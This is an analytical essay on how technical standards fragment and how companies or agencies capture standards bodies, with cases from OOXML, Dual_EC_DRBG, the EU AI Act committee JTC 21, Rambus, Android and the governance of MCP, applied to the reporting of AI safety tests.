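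Developers can agree on how to record the results of safety tests while they continue to experiment with the tests themselves. Varied tests are useful because two laboratories with different attackers may find different weaknesses in a model, whereas everyone who relies on one list of attacks will miss the same weaknesses. But nobody learns anything extra when one laboratory reports the attacker's success rate and another reports the defender's.

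### Choosing a remedy

Farrell and Simcoe's *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011) identifies four ways to make products work together. Users can choose independently until one standard wins, companies can negotiate in a standards body, everyone can follow a leader, or people can use converters or several systems at once. The best choice depends on why the standards split.

| Type of split | Typical sign | Remedy | Example |
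|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fork | Each version suits its own users | Accept both and agree on the information they must contain | SPDX and CycloneDX, approximately |
| Contested fork | One party changes its version whenever others catch up | Make incompatibility costly, for example through a large buyer or a regulator | AOL |
| Fragmentation | All sides want a common standard and delay or argue over which | Negotiate early in a neutral body and give each side something | V.90, ACP and A2A |
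| Splintering | Many parties chose without consulting each other | Use converters, then get everyone to move together | Railway track, AI safety guidance |

A committee works well against fragmentation because its members all want it to succeed. In a contested fork, such as the browser wars between Microsoft and Netscape, a company that opposes compatibility can join the committee and slow it down, or ignore the result, as messaging companies were free to do with the IETF's standard. Outside pressure may then be necessary, but the FCC's condition shows that it achieves little if it leaves out the service people use most.

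Anthropic and OpenAI reported prompt injection differently in September 2026. This could be splintering, since each company may have designed its report for its own purposes. If so, converters like those that Every Eval Ever uses for its 31 reporting formats would solve the formatting part of the problem. But a developer that does badly on shared tests may prefer reports that nobody can compare. One report cannot show which explanation is right. If a developer avoided a common format that was available at almost no cost, or changed its reports each time outsiders learned to convert them, buyers would have good reason to suspect a contested fork and to make the common format a condition of sale.

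## How standards committees decide, and how members capture them

The ITU settled the technical details of its modem standard in eleven months because both sides wanted a deal. Other committees argue for years, or approve a text that mainly suits one member. The outcome depends on a committee's rules and who takes part.

### Consensus and votes

Most standards bodies work by consensus, which does not require unanimity. Under the ISO and IEC definition, a committee has consensus when it has tried to reconcile competing views and no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. A committee can therefore proceed over one company's objection, but somebody has to judge whether that company is important enough to block consensus.

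At ISO, only national bodies vote, one per country, and companies join their committees to influence those votes. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries that have signed up to do the committee's work) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count. For example, if 30 participating members vote 14 to 6 in favour with 10 abstentions, and ten other countries all vote yes, the draft passes with the support of fewer than half of the participating members.

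The IETF has no members and holds no formal votes. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) explains that anyone can join its mailing lists and its three meetings a year. The chairs of a working group decide whether it has "rough consensus", sometimes after asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. Under IETF guidance, chairs should consider whether the group has answered each objection, not how many people raised it. Companies therefore gain less from filling a room with employees than they would in a body that counts votes, but they can still pay engineers to write drafts and chair groups.

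CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, bring together 34 national standards organisations (Euronews, 2025). Experts write a draft in working groups. The draft then goes to a public enquiry and a formal vote of the national members, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Each step gives opponents a chance to improve the text or delay it.

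### Speed against agreement

Farrell and Saloner's *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988) compares negotiating in a committee with committing to one's own technology and hoping that others follow. In a simplified version with the two firms from the fragmentation game, each firm earns 4 if both use its technology, 3 if both use its rival's and 1 if they use different technologies. Each round of delay reduces what they eventually earn by 10%.

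In the market, each firm chooses in every round whether to commit for good or wait. If only one commits, the other follows it. If both commit, they are stuck with two standards. Let p be the chance that a firm commits and V the average amount a firm earns. A firm earns 4 − 3p on average by committing and 3p + 0.9(1 − p)V by waiting. These amounts are equal when p is 4/9, so a firm is then willing to do either.

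In each round of committee talks, each of the two firms either insists or gives way. Each gives way 27% of the time, and the talks continue until at least one does. If both give way at once, they toss a coin.

| | Market | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Chance of ending with two standards | 29% | 0% |
| Average earnings per firm | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The committee is slower but better for both firms, which matches Farrell and Saloner's result. They also found that a mixed system, in which firms negotiate but may also commit on their own, does better still because the threat of a rival moving first speeds up the talks. Delay still lowers the firms' payoffs. They would have averaged 3.5 each if they had tossed a coin on the first day.

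Higher stakes lengthen negotiations. If each firm's gain from using its own technology rises from 1 to 2.5, the average negotiation in this example goes from 2.2 rounds to 4.5. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) looked for that effect at the IETF between 1993 and 2003. Many companies began taking part as the internet became commercial, and the time from first draft to published standard roughly doubled.

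Simcoe measured how commercial each working group was by the email addresses on its mailing list, taking a larger share of messages from company addresses as a sign that more members had a financial stake in the result. Busier editors or harder engineering problems might also have caused delays, so Simcoe compared standards with other documents from the same organisation, such as informational ones, which go through much of the same process but give companies less reason to disagree. Greater commercial participation was associated with a longer wait for standards relative to the other documents.

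That comparison makes it unlikely that workload explains the whole slowdown. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that companies were drawn to the subjects where agreeing on a standard was hardest anyway. An email address is also a crude guide to motive, since an engineer writing from a company address may be objecting to a real flaw.

Delay rarely hurts everyone equally. A company that already sells the dominant product can do without a standard for years, while a newcomer that needs one to reach customers may run out of money.

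### Choosing a friendly body

A company that expects trouble getting a proposal through one committee can take it to another. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes which standards body a company will choose when users cannot judge the proposal themselves and rely on the body's approval.

Suppose the proposal's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and neither the sponsor nor the users know it. A lenient body approves everything above 2, so the proposals it approves average 6. A strict body approves everything above 6, and those average 8. If users will adopt a proposal with an expected quality of 6, the sponsor goes to the lenient body and has an 80% chance of approval. If users insist on 8, the sponsor has to go to the strict body, and the chance falls to 40%.

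The sponsor can also make a concession, such as a free patent licence. If users value that as much as one point of quality, a body that approves everything above 4 is strict enough to persuade them, and the chance of approval is 60%. Lerner and Tirole concluded that sponsors with attractive technology can choose a friendlier body and concede less. In 2007, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole examined the rules of several dozen standards bodies and found that friendlier bodies did tend to ask for smaller concessions.

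Forum shopping does little damage in the model because users know how lenient each standards body is and discount its approval accordingly. Buyers of AI systems may not know this. A hospital might see that a standards body has approved a safety test without knowing that all the body's members were developers, and a patient would probably not know that the test existed.

### A test for capture

Every standard suits some companies better than others, so a company's gain from a standard is weak evidence of capture. To tell capture from ordinary advantage, it helps to ask who controlled the text, what changed in that party's favour, and who was worse off as a result.

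All three questions need an answer, because no single answer is enough to show capture. A company may write most of a standard because nobody else volunteered. A change that helps one member may also be the best engineering. And a standard that no one controlled can still hurt outsiders, as the 1886 change of gauge on Southern railways presumably hurt suppliers of broad-gauge equipment.

### Microsoft's document format at ISO

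In 2006 ISO approved OpenDocument (ODF), an open format for text files and spreadsheets that Microsoft's competitors supported. Some governments, including Massachusetts, wanted public records in open formats, which threatened sales of Microsoft Office. Microsoft submitted its own new format, Office Open XML (OOXML), to Ecma International, an industry standards body. The committee's terms of reference required a standard fully compatible with Microsoft's format, so the committee could document and tidy the design but not replace it.

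Ecma approved about 6,000 pages in December 2006 and sent them to ISO and IEC on a fast track, which gave national bodies five months to review and vote on them. In the vote that closed in September 2007, 17 participating members voted yes and 15 voted no, a 53% approval rate that was well short of the required two-thirds. Of all votes cast, 26% were against, just over the limit.

The voting caused a scandal. About ten countries had upgraded to participating membership shortly before the deadline, and most of them voted yes. In Sweden, about twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just in time to vote for approval. A Microsoft employee had written to partners offering them marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft called the message a mistake and said it had retracted the offer. The Swedish standards institute annulled the result because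 one company had voted more than once.

National bodies had also sent some 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates. In February 2008, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with more than 1,000 proposed changes. They discussed only a fraction and settled most of the rest in a single written ballot. Countries could then revise their votes, and the count among participating members moved to 24 in favor and 8 against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

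Microsoft plainly controlled the starting text and also tried to influence the votes. It gained an ISO number, which let Office compete where governments asked for an open standard. The harm is more difficult to establish. Governments that had hoped for one common format got two, and the text described many quirks of older Microsoft programs that rivals would struggle to copy. The Geneva meeting moved these features into a "transitional" version for old documents and kept a cleaner "strict" version for new ones, but Office 2010 still saved new files in the transitional version. Alex Brown, who chaired the meeting, complained publicly that Microsoft was failing to keep its side of the bargain.

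But the process forced Microsoft to document a format that most offices would have used anyway, and competitors' programs can now read and write it. The case looks like capture of the approval process, but users probably lost less than the conduct of the vote suggests, because Microsoft's market share did more than ISO's approval to make the format common.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and spies on foreign ones, had championed one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG.

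The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point by a number, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s. In each round it does the following:

1. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of the result as its random output.
2. It multiplies P by s and uses that result as the next secret number.

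Suppose whoever chose the points also knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person can take an output and recover s × Q by trying the 65,536 possible values of the digits the generator held back. Multiplying by d gives d × s × Q, which equals s × P, the next secret. They can then calculate everything the generator will produce. Nobody else can find d from P and Q.

Before NIST finished the standard, cryptographers showed in two separate analyses that the output was not quite random. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, gave a short conference talk on the possibility of a hidden d, a number relating the standard's two points that would let anyone who knew it predict the output. The standard did not explain where the points came from. It included a way for users to generate their own, but developers seeking government certification for their software had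 to use the published ones. NIST kept the method in its 2012 revision.

In September 2013 the New York Times, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had put the weakness into the standard. NIST then advised against using the method, Dual_EC_DRBG, and later removed it from the standard. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software.

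The NSA supplied the points, so it controlled the part of the standard that mattered. No one has published the number d, and the agency has not admitted to having it, but it is hard to see an innocent reason for choosing the slowest of the four methods and not explaining where its points came from. The harm went beyond people the NSA might have wanted to watch. Juniper Networks used the method in its firewalls with its own Q. Checkoway and colleagues (2016) showed that intruders had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, which would have let them read traffic that the firewalls encrypted. Juniper did not disclose the intrusion until December 2015.

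The NSA needed only NIST's trust, whereas Microsoft needed votes from national bodies. Outside advisers who reviewed the NSA affair in 2014 told NIST to hire more cryptographers of its own. Public comments had not been enough, because the officials who received them deferred to the NSA, which had the most expertise. A shared prompt injection test could fail in the same way if one laboratory supplied the attacks.

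### The committee for the EU's AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write European standards for AI. Slides from the committee in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) set out its timetable. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, when the act's rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply. As of September 2025, the committee expected to deliver only the first of its standards in the second half of 2026.

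The causes listed in the slides are the complexity of the work, the time consensus takes and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the standards organisations had few resources and that JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025.

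In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission also considered whether the existing management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could meet the act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that it could not, because the standard's idea of risk and its overall aim differed too much from the act's. Companies that already held 42001 certificates therefore could not rely on them alone to meet the requirement.

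In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Working groups would see the drafts for information and final comments, and the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. If the enquiry went well, there would be no formal vote, and the committee would address any comments in the next version.

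The boards called this shortened procedure exceptional and temporary. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several of the key people involved opposed it, and the law firm CMS described warnings from committee members that it could undermine consensus. It mainly disadvantages those who find a mistake late. The committee can usually act on comments from the enquiry before the final vote, but under the shortened procedure, a trade union that spots a serious gap during the enquiry may see the standard come into use with the gap still there.

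A smaller drafting group also gives more influence to people who were already active, and a company can more easily afford to keep an engineer on a committee for years than a charity can. The group may not have favoured companies, but if it did, objectors had fewer chances to correct it. The pressure for speed extends beyond AI. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a general reform that cuts formal votes to four weeks.

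JTC 21's draft standard for quality management went to public enquiry, where countries could vote and comment on it, from October 30, 2025 to January 22, 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 as EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, more than three years after the Commission's first request. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal on October 14, so companies that follow it can now be legally presumed to comply.

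In July 2026 the AI Act standards on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, data quality, human oversight and logging were all still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office. By then EU legislators had postponed the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked up the 143 members of JTC 21 and reported in *Bias Baked In* (January 2025) that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman cited a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

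Both counts may be accurate. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, whereas a consultant answering the questionnaire could tick "independent". Reclassifying one member in ten would reverse the majority. People who care about diversity may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. Better data would not settle the matter, though, because a consultant's clients matter more than the label, and members do not have to disclose their clients.

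A group's numbers are a rough guide to its power. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. EU grants help to pay for this work. They average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The environmental group ECOS, which also gets a grant, mostly follows the AI work without taking part in technical discussions.

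Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. When CEN and CENELEC experts use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, their code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else took part or whom those participants work for. Working documents stay inside the organisations. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had no list of the experts' employers.

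Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and make the minutes public. The Commission replied that applying its rules for expert groups, which bar conflicts of interest, would shut out AI developers and their expertise. It also argued that disclosing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards.

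The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on November 25, 2026, finding no maladministration. Her decision, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But it also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so. Two days later, the Ombudsman repeated that request in the headline of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

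The case for capture is incomplete when judged by the three questions. Companies have a large presence, but Corporate Europe Observatory's membership figures do not show which clause companies changed or which group the change harmed. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 counts against capture, since adopting that standard would have been the easy option for much of the industry. However, outsiders cannot rule capture out, because JTC 21 keeps private the kinds of records that exposed earlier cases. Proof of Microsoft's conduct in Sweden came from an employee's email to partner companies, and proof of the NSA's role came largely from leaked documents.

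The Commission's argument about sales is reasonable for draft standards, which people might read instead of buying the final version. It does not apply to a list of experts and their employers, because nobody buys a standard to find out who wrote it. Publishing that list would cost CEN and CENELEC little and would answer much of the complaint.

### Expertise and self-made yardsticks

Companies dominate many committees for the good reason that they know the technology. The Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Mueller and Yoo argue more broadly, much as Yoo did alone in 2026, that private standards bodies that are open to all and work by consensus are the best available way to govern AI, because they also adapt quickly and work across borders.

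Mueller and Yoo accept that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. But they argue that critics compare standards bodies with an ideal that does not exist. Regulators accountable to voters tend to be slow, and the people who best represent society's values tend to lack the technical knowledge to write workable rules. Mueller and Yoo think standards bodies should be compared with real governments, and that careful design and public support can limit capture.

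The comparison is fair, and Dual_EC_DRBG supports it, since a government agency subverted that standard. JTC 21 is some evidence against the claim about speed, but it was writing standards to a government's specification and under its review, so it is partly an example of the regulation that Mueller and Yoo want to avoid. MCP, which no government requested, won the support of OpenAI and Google within five months of its launch.

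Their argument is weaker where users cannot easily abandon a bad standard. A company that ignores a harmonised standard, for example, has to prove its compliance some other way.

Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. The prompt injection results from September 2026 fit that description because each laboratory chose its own attacker. Rivals and consumer groups can at least object to a test in a committee, but a laboratory that designs its own test doesn't have to persuade anyone.

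The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Mueller and Yoo defend open committees, while Cofone's charge is most serious where no committee or regulator has finished its work. A slow committee strengthens the companies whose influence its consensus rules are meant to limit, because a developer that dislikes a draft can keep its own test in use during the debate without having to win it.

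## How companies control standards through products, code and patents

A company can gain control of a standard without winning a committee vote, by making the product through which most people use the standard, holding a patent that everyone who follows the standard needs, or supplying something else that other companies depend on.

### Embrace and extend

In 1995 most people browsed the web with Netscape Navigator. Pages written in HTML, an open format, worked on any operating system, which gave people less reason to buy Microsoft's Windows. In a memo that year, Bill Gates told Microsoft's managers to find browser features that would appeal to Windows customers and to get computer makers to install the company's browser on new machines.

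Simcoe and Watson describe the strategy critics came to call "embrace, extend and extinguish". A company first supports an open standard, so customers lose nothing by moving to its product. It then adds features that work only in its product. Once most people use the product, developers write software that relies on the added features, and rival products that follow the published specification stop working properly.

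The last step needs a large market share. Microsoft's Internet Explorer grew from just over 3% of browser use in 1996 to more than 30% in 1998 and about 90% by the early 2000s, largely because computer makers preinstalled it. A page that worked only in Internet Explorer would have failed for almost 97% of visitors in 1996 but only about 10% by the early 2000s. In between, some sites displayed logos such as "Best Viewed With Internet Explorer", and many developers built each site twice.

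Microsoft treated Java in a similar way. Sun Microsystems had designed this programming language so that the same program could run on any operating system. Microsoft licensed Java, left out some components and added Windows-only features to its tools for Java programmers. Sun sued in 1997. Its position was strong because it owned the Java name and the compatibility tests, and in 1998 a court barred Microsoft from using the "Java Compatible" logo. Microsoft settled in 2001 for $20 million.

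The US government also sued Microsoft, and the trial judge rejected its argument that it had only been making Java run better on Windows. In 2001, after Internet Explorer had already beaten Netscape, an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, though it overturned an order to split the company. The court accepted Microsoft's incompatible version of Java because it ran programs faster, but objected to Microsoft misleading programmers into believing that their programs would also run on other systems. Under that ruling, at least, a company may lawfully extend a standard if it is honest about doing so.

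In 1998, web developers founded the Web Standards Project, which published "acid tests", pages that display correctly only in a browser that follows the specifications. Anyone could run a test and see whether a browser failed. Simcoe and Watson credit the project and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that then published HTML, with helping to prevent a permanent split in HTML. Competition probably mattered as much. Internet Explorer passed the second acid test, published in 2005, only in 2009, after Firefox had won over many of its users.

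The maker of a dominant AI platform could extend a schema for safety tests by adding fields that only its own software can read. A conformance test for the schema would expose this, but that would help buyers only if they had another platform to switch to.

### When implementers overrule the standards body

The W3C finished HTML 4.01 in 1999 and then worked on a stricter successor, XHTML 2. It was incompatible with existing pages, so browser makers had little interest in it. At a W3C workshop in 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, but most participants voted against the proposal. People from Apple, Mozilla and Opera then formed their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG).

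The WHATWG wrote a draft of HTML that added new features and described in detail how browsers handled real pages, including badly written ones. The W3C adopted the draft as a starting point in 2007 and abandoned XHTML 2 in 2009. The two organisations later disagreed over whether to publish numbered editions or one text that editors update continuously, and for several years each published its own version of HTML. Browser makers mostly followed the WHATWG's. In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing a separate version, and it now reviews the WHATWG's text and can endorse snapshots of it.

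The W3C had the official name and the formal procedure, but its text had no effect unless browser makers implemented it. When the browser makers prevailed, developers got a single HTML standard that matches what browsers do. Four companies, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, also gained seats on the WHATWG's steering group. Publishers and disability organisations can comment on proposals but have no seat.

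A new feature normally needs the support of at least two browser makers, which stops any one of them from adding to the standard alone. That check weakened in 2020, when Microsoft rebuilt its browser on Google's engine, leaving only three major engines, made by Google, Apple and Mozilla. AI laboratories could overrule a standards body in the same way. If the few companies that make the most capable models all ignored an official test method and reported results using another, the official method would not be the standard in practice.

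### Patents disclosed late

A patent is worth more after a committee writes it into a standard. Suppose a patented feature saves chipmakers $1 a chip compared with the next best design. Before the committee decides, the owner can charge at most $1, because at a higher price the committee would choose the alternative. Once factories have adopted the feature, switching might cost another $5 a chip, and the owner can charge up to $6. Economists call this *hold-up*.

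Rambus, which designs memory technology, joined the memory-chip standards body JEDEC in the early 1990s and left in 1996. Patent law let it file new claims based on the description in its 1990 patent application and keep the 1990 date. It drafted claims to cover features that JEDEC's members were discussing, including dual-edge clocking, which sends data on both the rise and the fall of a chip's timing signal. Rambus did not tell the committee. JEDEC put the features into its standards, and from about 2000 Rambus demanded royalties from manufacturers.

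Courts struggled to identify which rule Rambus had broken. In 2003 a US appeals court threw out a fraud verdict against it, partly because JEDEC had only vaguely defined its members' duty to disclose patent interests. The Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2006 that Rambus had gained a monopoly by deception, but another appeals court overturned that ruling in 2008 because the commission had not shown that JEDEC would have chosen different technology if Rambus had disclosed its own. JEDEC might only have negotiated a lower price, and the court did not count losing that chance as harm to competition.

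Rambus did make concessions in Europe. In 2009 it agreed that for five years it would charge no royalties for the two chip standards JEDEC had based on work done while Rambus was a member, and no more than 1.5% for later ones.

The W3C has used a clearer rule since 2004. A company that joins one of its working groups must license any patent essential to the group's standard free of charge, unless it names the patent by a deadline early in the process. At JEDEC, a company could profit by not disclosing its patents. The W3C rule does not bind companies that never join, so it reduces the risk of hold-up without removing it.

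### Contracts that forbid forks

Android's core code is open source, so anyone may copy and change it, as Amazon did for its Kindle Fire tablets. Google's control came from apps that were not open, especially the Play Store. Manufacturers that wanted the Play Store and Google Search had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, promising not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. A manufacturer that sold even one tablet running Amazon's version would have risked losing the Play Store on all its phones.

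In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android contracts. Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026) reports that the Commission found the contracts had restricted the development of alternative versions of Android. Google argued that incompatible versions would hurt app developers and damage Android's reputation. The Commission replied that Google could set technical requirements for devices carrying its own apps without controlling what else a manufacturer sold.

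In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a part of the decision about revenue-sharing and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on July 2, 2026, and rejected the argument that the contracts were objectively justified (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). Batchelor, Terra and Leshev expect the court's reasoning to make abuse easier to prove in future cases (*Google Android, the Final Chapter*, 2026).

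Google loosened its European contracts soon after the 2018 decision, but the final ruling came eight years later. The ruling came too late to help a rival that needed manufacturers in 2011, the year the Commission said the abuse began. Simcoe and Watson point out that Google has been on both sides of the argument, because it built Android partly by copying Java's interfaces. Oracle, which had bought Java's developer Sun, sued over the copying, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that it was fair use.

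### What MCP's change of ownership changed

Anthropic owned MCP for its first year, then donated it on December 9, 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. The maintainers wrote in Model Context Protocol (2025) that "little changes" for the project, and Anthropic said MCP's governance model would "remain unchanged".

MCP now legally belongs to LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company that must approve any change to the project's governance. LF Projects' policies also cover the use of the MCP name. This matters because, as the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) argues, a company that alone owns a project's name has an advantage over everyone else who works on it.

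The rules published by the Model Context Protocol project leave control of the text with the people who held it before.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Wording of the protocol | Core Maintainers vote, and Lead Maintainers can veto |
| Choice of Core Maintainers | Lead Maintainers |
| Choice of a new Lead Maintainer | Any remaining Lead Maintainer |
| Changes to these rules | Lead Maintainers propose, two-thirds of Core Maintainers and LF Projects must approve |
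| Budget, foundation members, new projects | The foundation's Governing Board |

In December 2026 Anthropic employed four of the eight Core Maintainers, including both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI employed one each. Changing the rules takes six votes, so Anthropic's staff could block a change but could not pass one alone.

Soria Parra (2025) proposed the rules on succession and amendments in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, four days before the donation. The proposal rejected electing new leads as slow and disruptive. Delimarsky became a lead in April 2026 by appointment, not election.

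The Model Context Protocol project has tried to limit the power of any one employer. Seats belong to individuals, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the seat, but a company can also increase its share by hiring someone who already has one. To prevent what the project calls "organizational capture", a newcomer seeking formal membership normally needs two sponsors from different organisations. However, one Core or Lead Maintainer can sponsor a newcomer alone, and the Lead Maintainers can appoint Core Maintainers directly.

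Companies can buy influence in the Agentic AI Foundation through membership. Platinum membership costs $350,000 and comes with a guaranteed board seat, but all eight places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect people to a shared seat. Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on their size, and can join working groups. Universities, charities and public bodies can join free as associates but get no vote. The foundation had 247 members by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Stanford University and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, were among the newest associates.

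No level of membership gives a company a vote on MCP's text, so a company that wants to change the protocol would do better to pay an engineer to work on it for a few years than to buy a Platinum membership.

There is little sign so far that Anthropic has used its position against others. A working group driven by Kurtis Van Gent of Google led the proposal to let any machine answer any request, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026). The change became a main feature of the July 2026 revision and helped companies that sell hosting, including Anthropic's rivals. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) credits the foundation's neutrality with letting OpenAI and Anthropic agree on a shared way for tools to display interactive screens. Nalley has an interest in the foundation's success because he chairs its board and works for Amazon, but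 both companies did adopt the result within weeks. Judged by the three questions that separate capture from ordinary advantage, Anthropic clearly controls the text, but nobody has pointed to a change that favoured it at others' expense.

### Signs that outsiders can check

An outsider rarely sees a company use its power over a standard, but can often see whether it has that power.

| Sign | Why it matters | MCP in December 2026 |
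|---|---|---|
| Share of senior editors from one employer | They can favour their employer's needs, even without meaning to | Four of eight, including both with a veto |
| Independent implementations | A standard with one codebase means whatever that code does | Many products, but much of their code comes from the project's shared kits |
| Owner of the name | The owner can decide who may claim to follow the standard | LF Projects |
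| Control of the tests | Whoever writes the tests settles disputes over meaning | The project, with an Anthropic engineer leading the work |
| Licence for the text | An open licence lets others leave and take the text with them | Open (Apache 2.0) |

The IETF asks for at least two independent implementations that work together before giving a specification its highest status. Ten companies that build products with the same software kit have only one implementation between them, and whoever maintains the kit can change how the standard works in practice without changing its text.

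A reference implementation shows only one valid reading of a specification, as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project points out, whereas a conformance test sets out what every implementation must do. Since July 2026, proposals to change MCP have had to include conformance tests. Paul Carleton of Anthropic drives that work, according to the programme of AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026). Public tests are less worrying than private ones because others can object to them. Tests make up most of the content of a safety standard, so the owner of a hidden test set has nearly complete control over it.

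These signs show that a company could control a standard, but not whether it does. A record of decisions that went against the main sponsor would be better evidence of independence. MCP's rules make such a record possible because the leads should explain their reasoning in public. An outsider could count how often they use the veto, and on whose proposals.

### The case for a single sponsor

A powerful sponsor can end splintering when independent adopters cannot. Early car parts came in many sizes, so tyre makers had to fit a wide range of wheels. Trade committees eventually reduced the variety, but Ford or General Motors could tell their suppliers which sizes to make. AT&T made Unix sellers meet several standards before they could use its System V brand. This improved compatibility but did not end the split between System V and BSD. Simcoe and Watson suggest that such sponsors may do better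 than committees when technology is changing fast. The Unix developed jointly by members of the Open Software Foundation lost to AT&T's.

MCP is evidence for this view. Two people with the final say can settle an argument that might take a committee a year, and MCP's maintainers made a disruptive revision within eight months of joining the foundation.

Microsoft and Google also led standards that millions of people found useful. They were dangerous sponsors because each had another business that the standard could threaten, Windows for Microsoft and search for Google. A sponsor that earns more as a standard spreads has good reason to be fair until openness helps its rivals more than itself. A laboratory that sponsors a safety test has this conflict from the start, because the test ranks its own models. The argument for a single sponsor is therefore much stronger for a file format than for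 a safety test. The sponsor of a test should at least let others supply some of the attacks.

### The right to fork

Many open-source projects have a leader with nearly unlimited power, yet few of those leaders abuse it. In *Governance without rules*, Peterson attributes this to the threat of a fork, since contributors can copy the code and continue elsewhere if the leader behaves badly. Peterson argues that standards committees usually lack this check, because a standard depends on its publisher's reputation and its licence often forbids copying, and that they therefore need detailed procedures.

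The history of HTML gave W3C members a reason to want the right to fork its specifications as a check on the W3C. *Forking and Standards* calls the W3C a "single point of failure" for HTML between 1999 and 2006. It treats an open licence as a promise by the W3C to be a good steward, because contributors could leave if it were not. In *W3C Specifications Should Use an Open License*, Berjon adds that forks take a lot of work, so people attempt them only when something is wrong, and the standards body can learn from a fork what the problem is. Berjon knew of several attempts to fork W3C specifications, and the W3C's restrictive licence had not helped in any of them.

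The strongest objection to forks is that they hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Berjon accepts that when web standards diverge, users of some accessibility tools, which are costly to upgrade and slow to change, suffer more than others.

How much the right to fork restrains a sponsor depends on who would leave. In the adoption model, a standard that everyone uses is worth 12 points to each developer. If 30% of developers left together, their own version would be worth only 3.6 points to each of them, so the sponsor could make the original up to 8.4 points worse for them before leaving became the better choice. If 70% left, the limit would be 3.6 points. The work of maintaining a fork raises both limits, while a converter between the versions lowers them. The browser makers could leave the W3C because they made almost everyone's browsers. Android manufacturers had the same legal right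 to fork, but they would have lost the Play Store.

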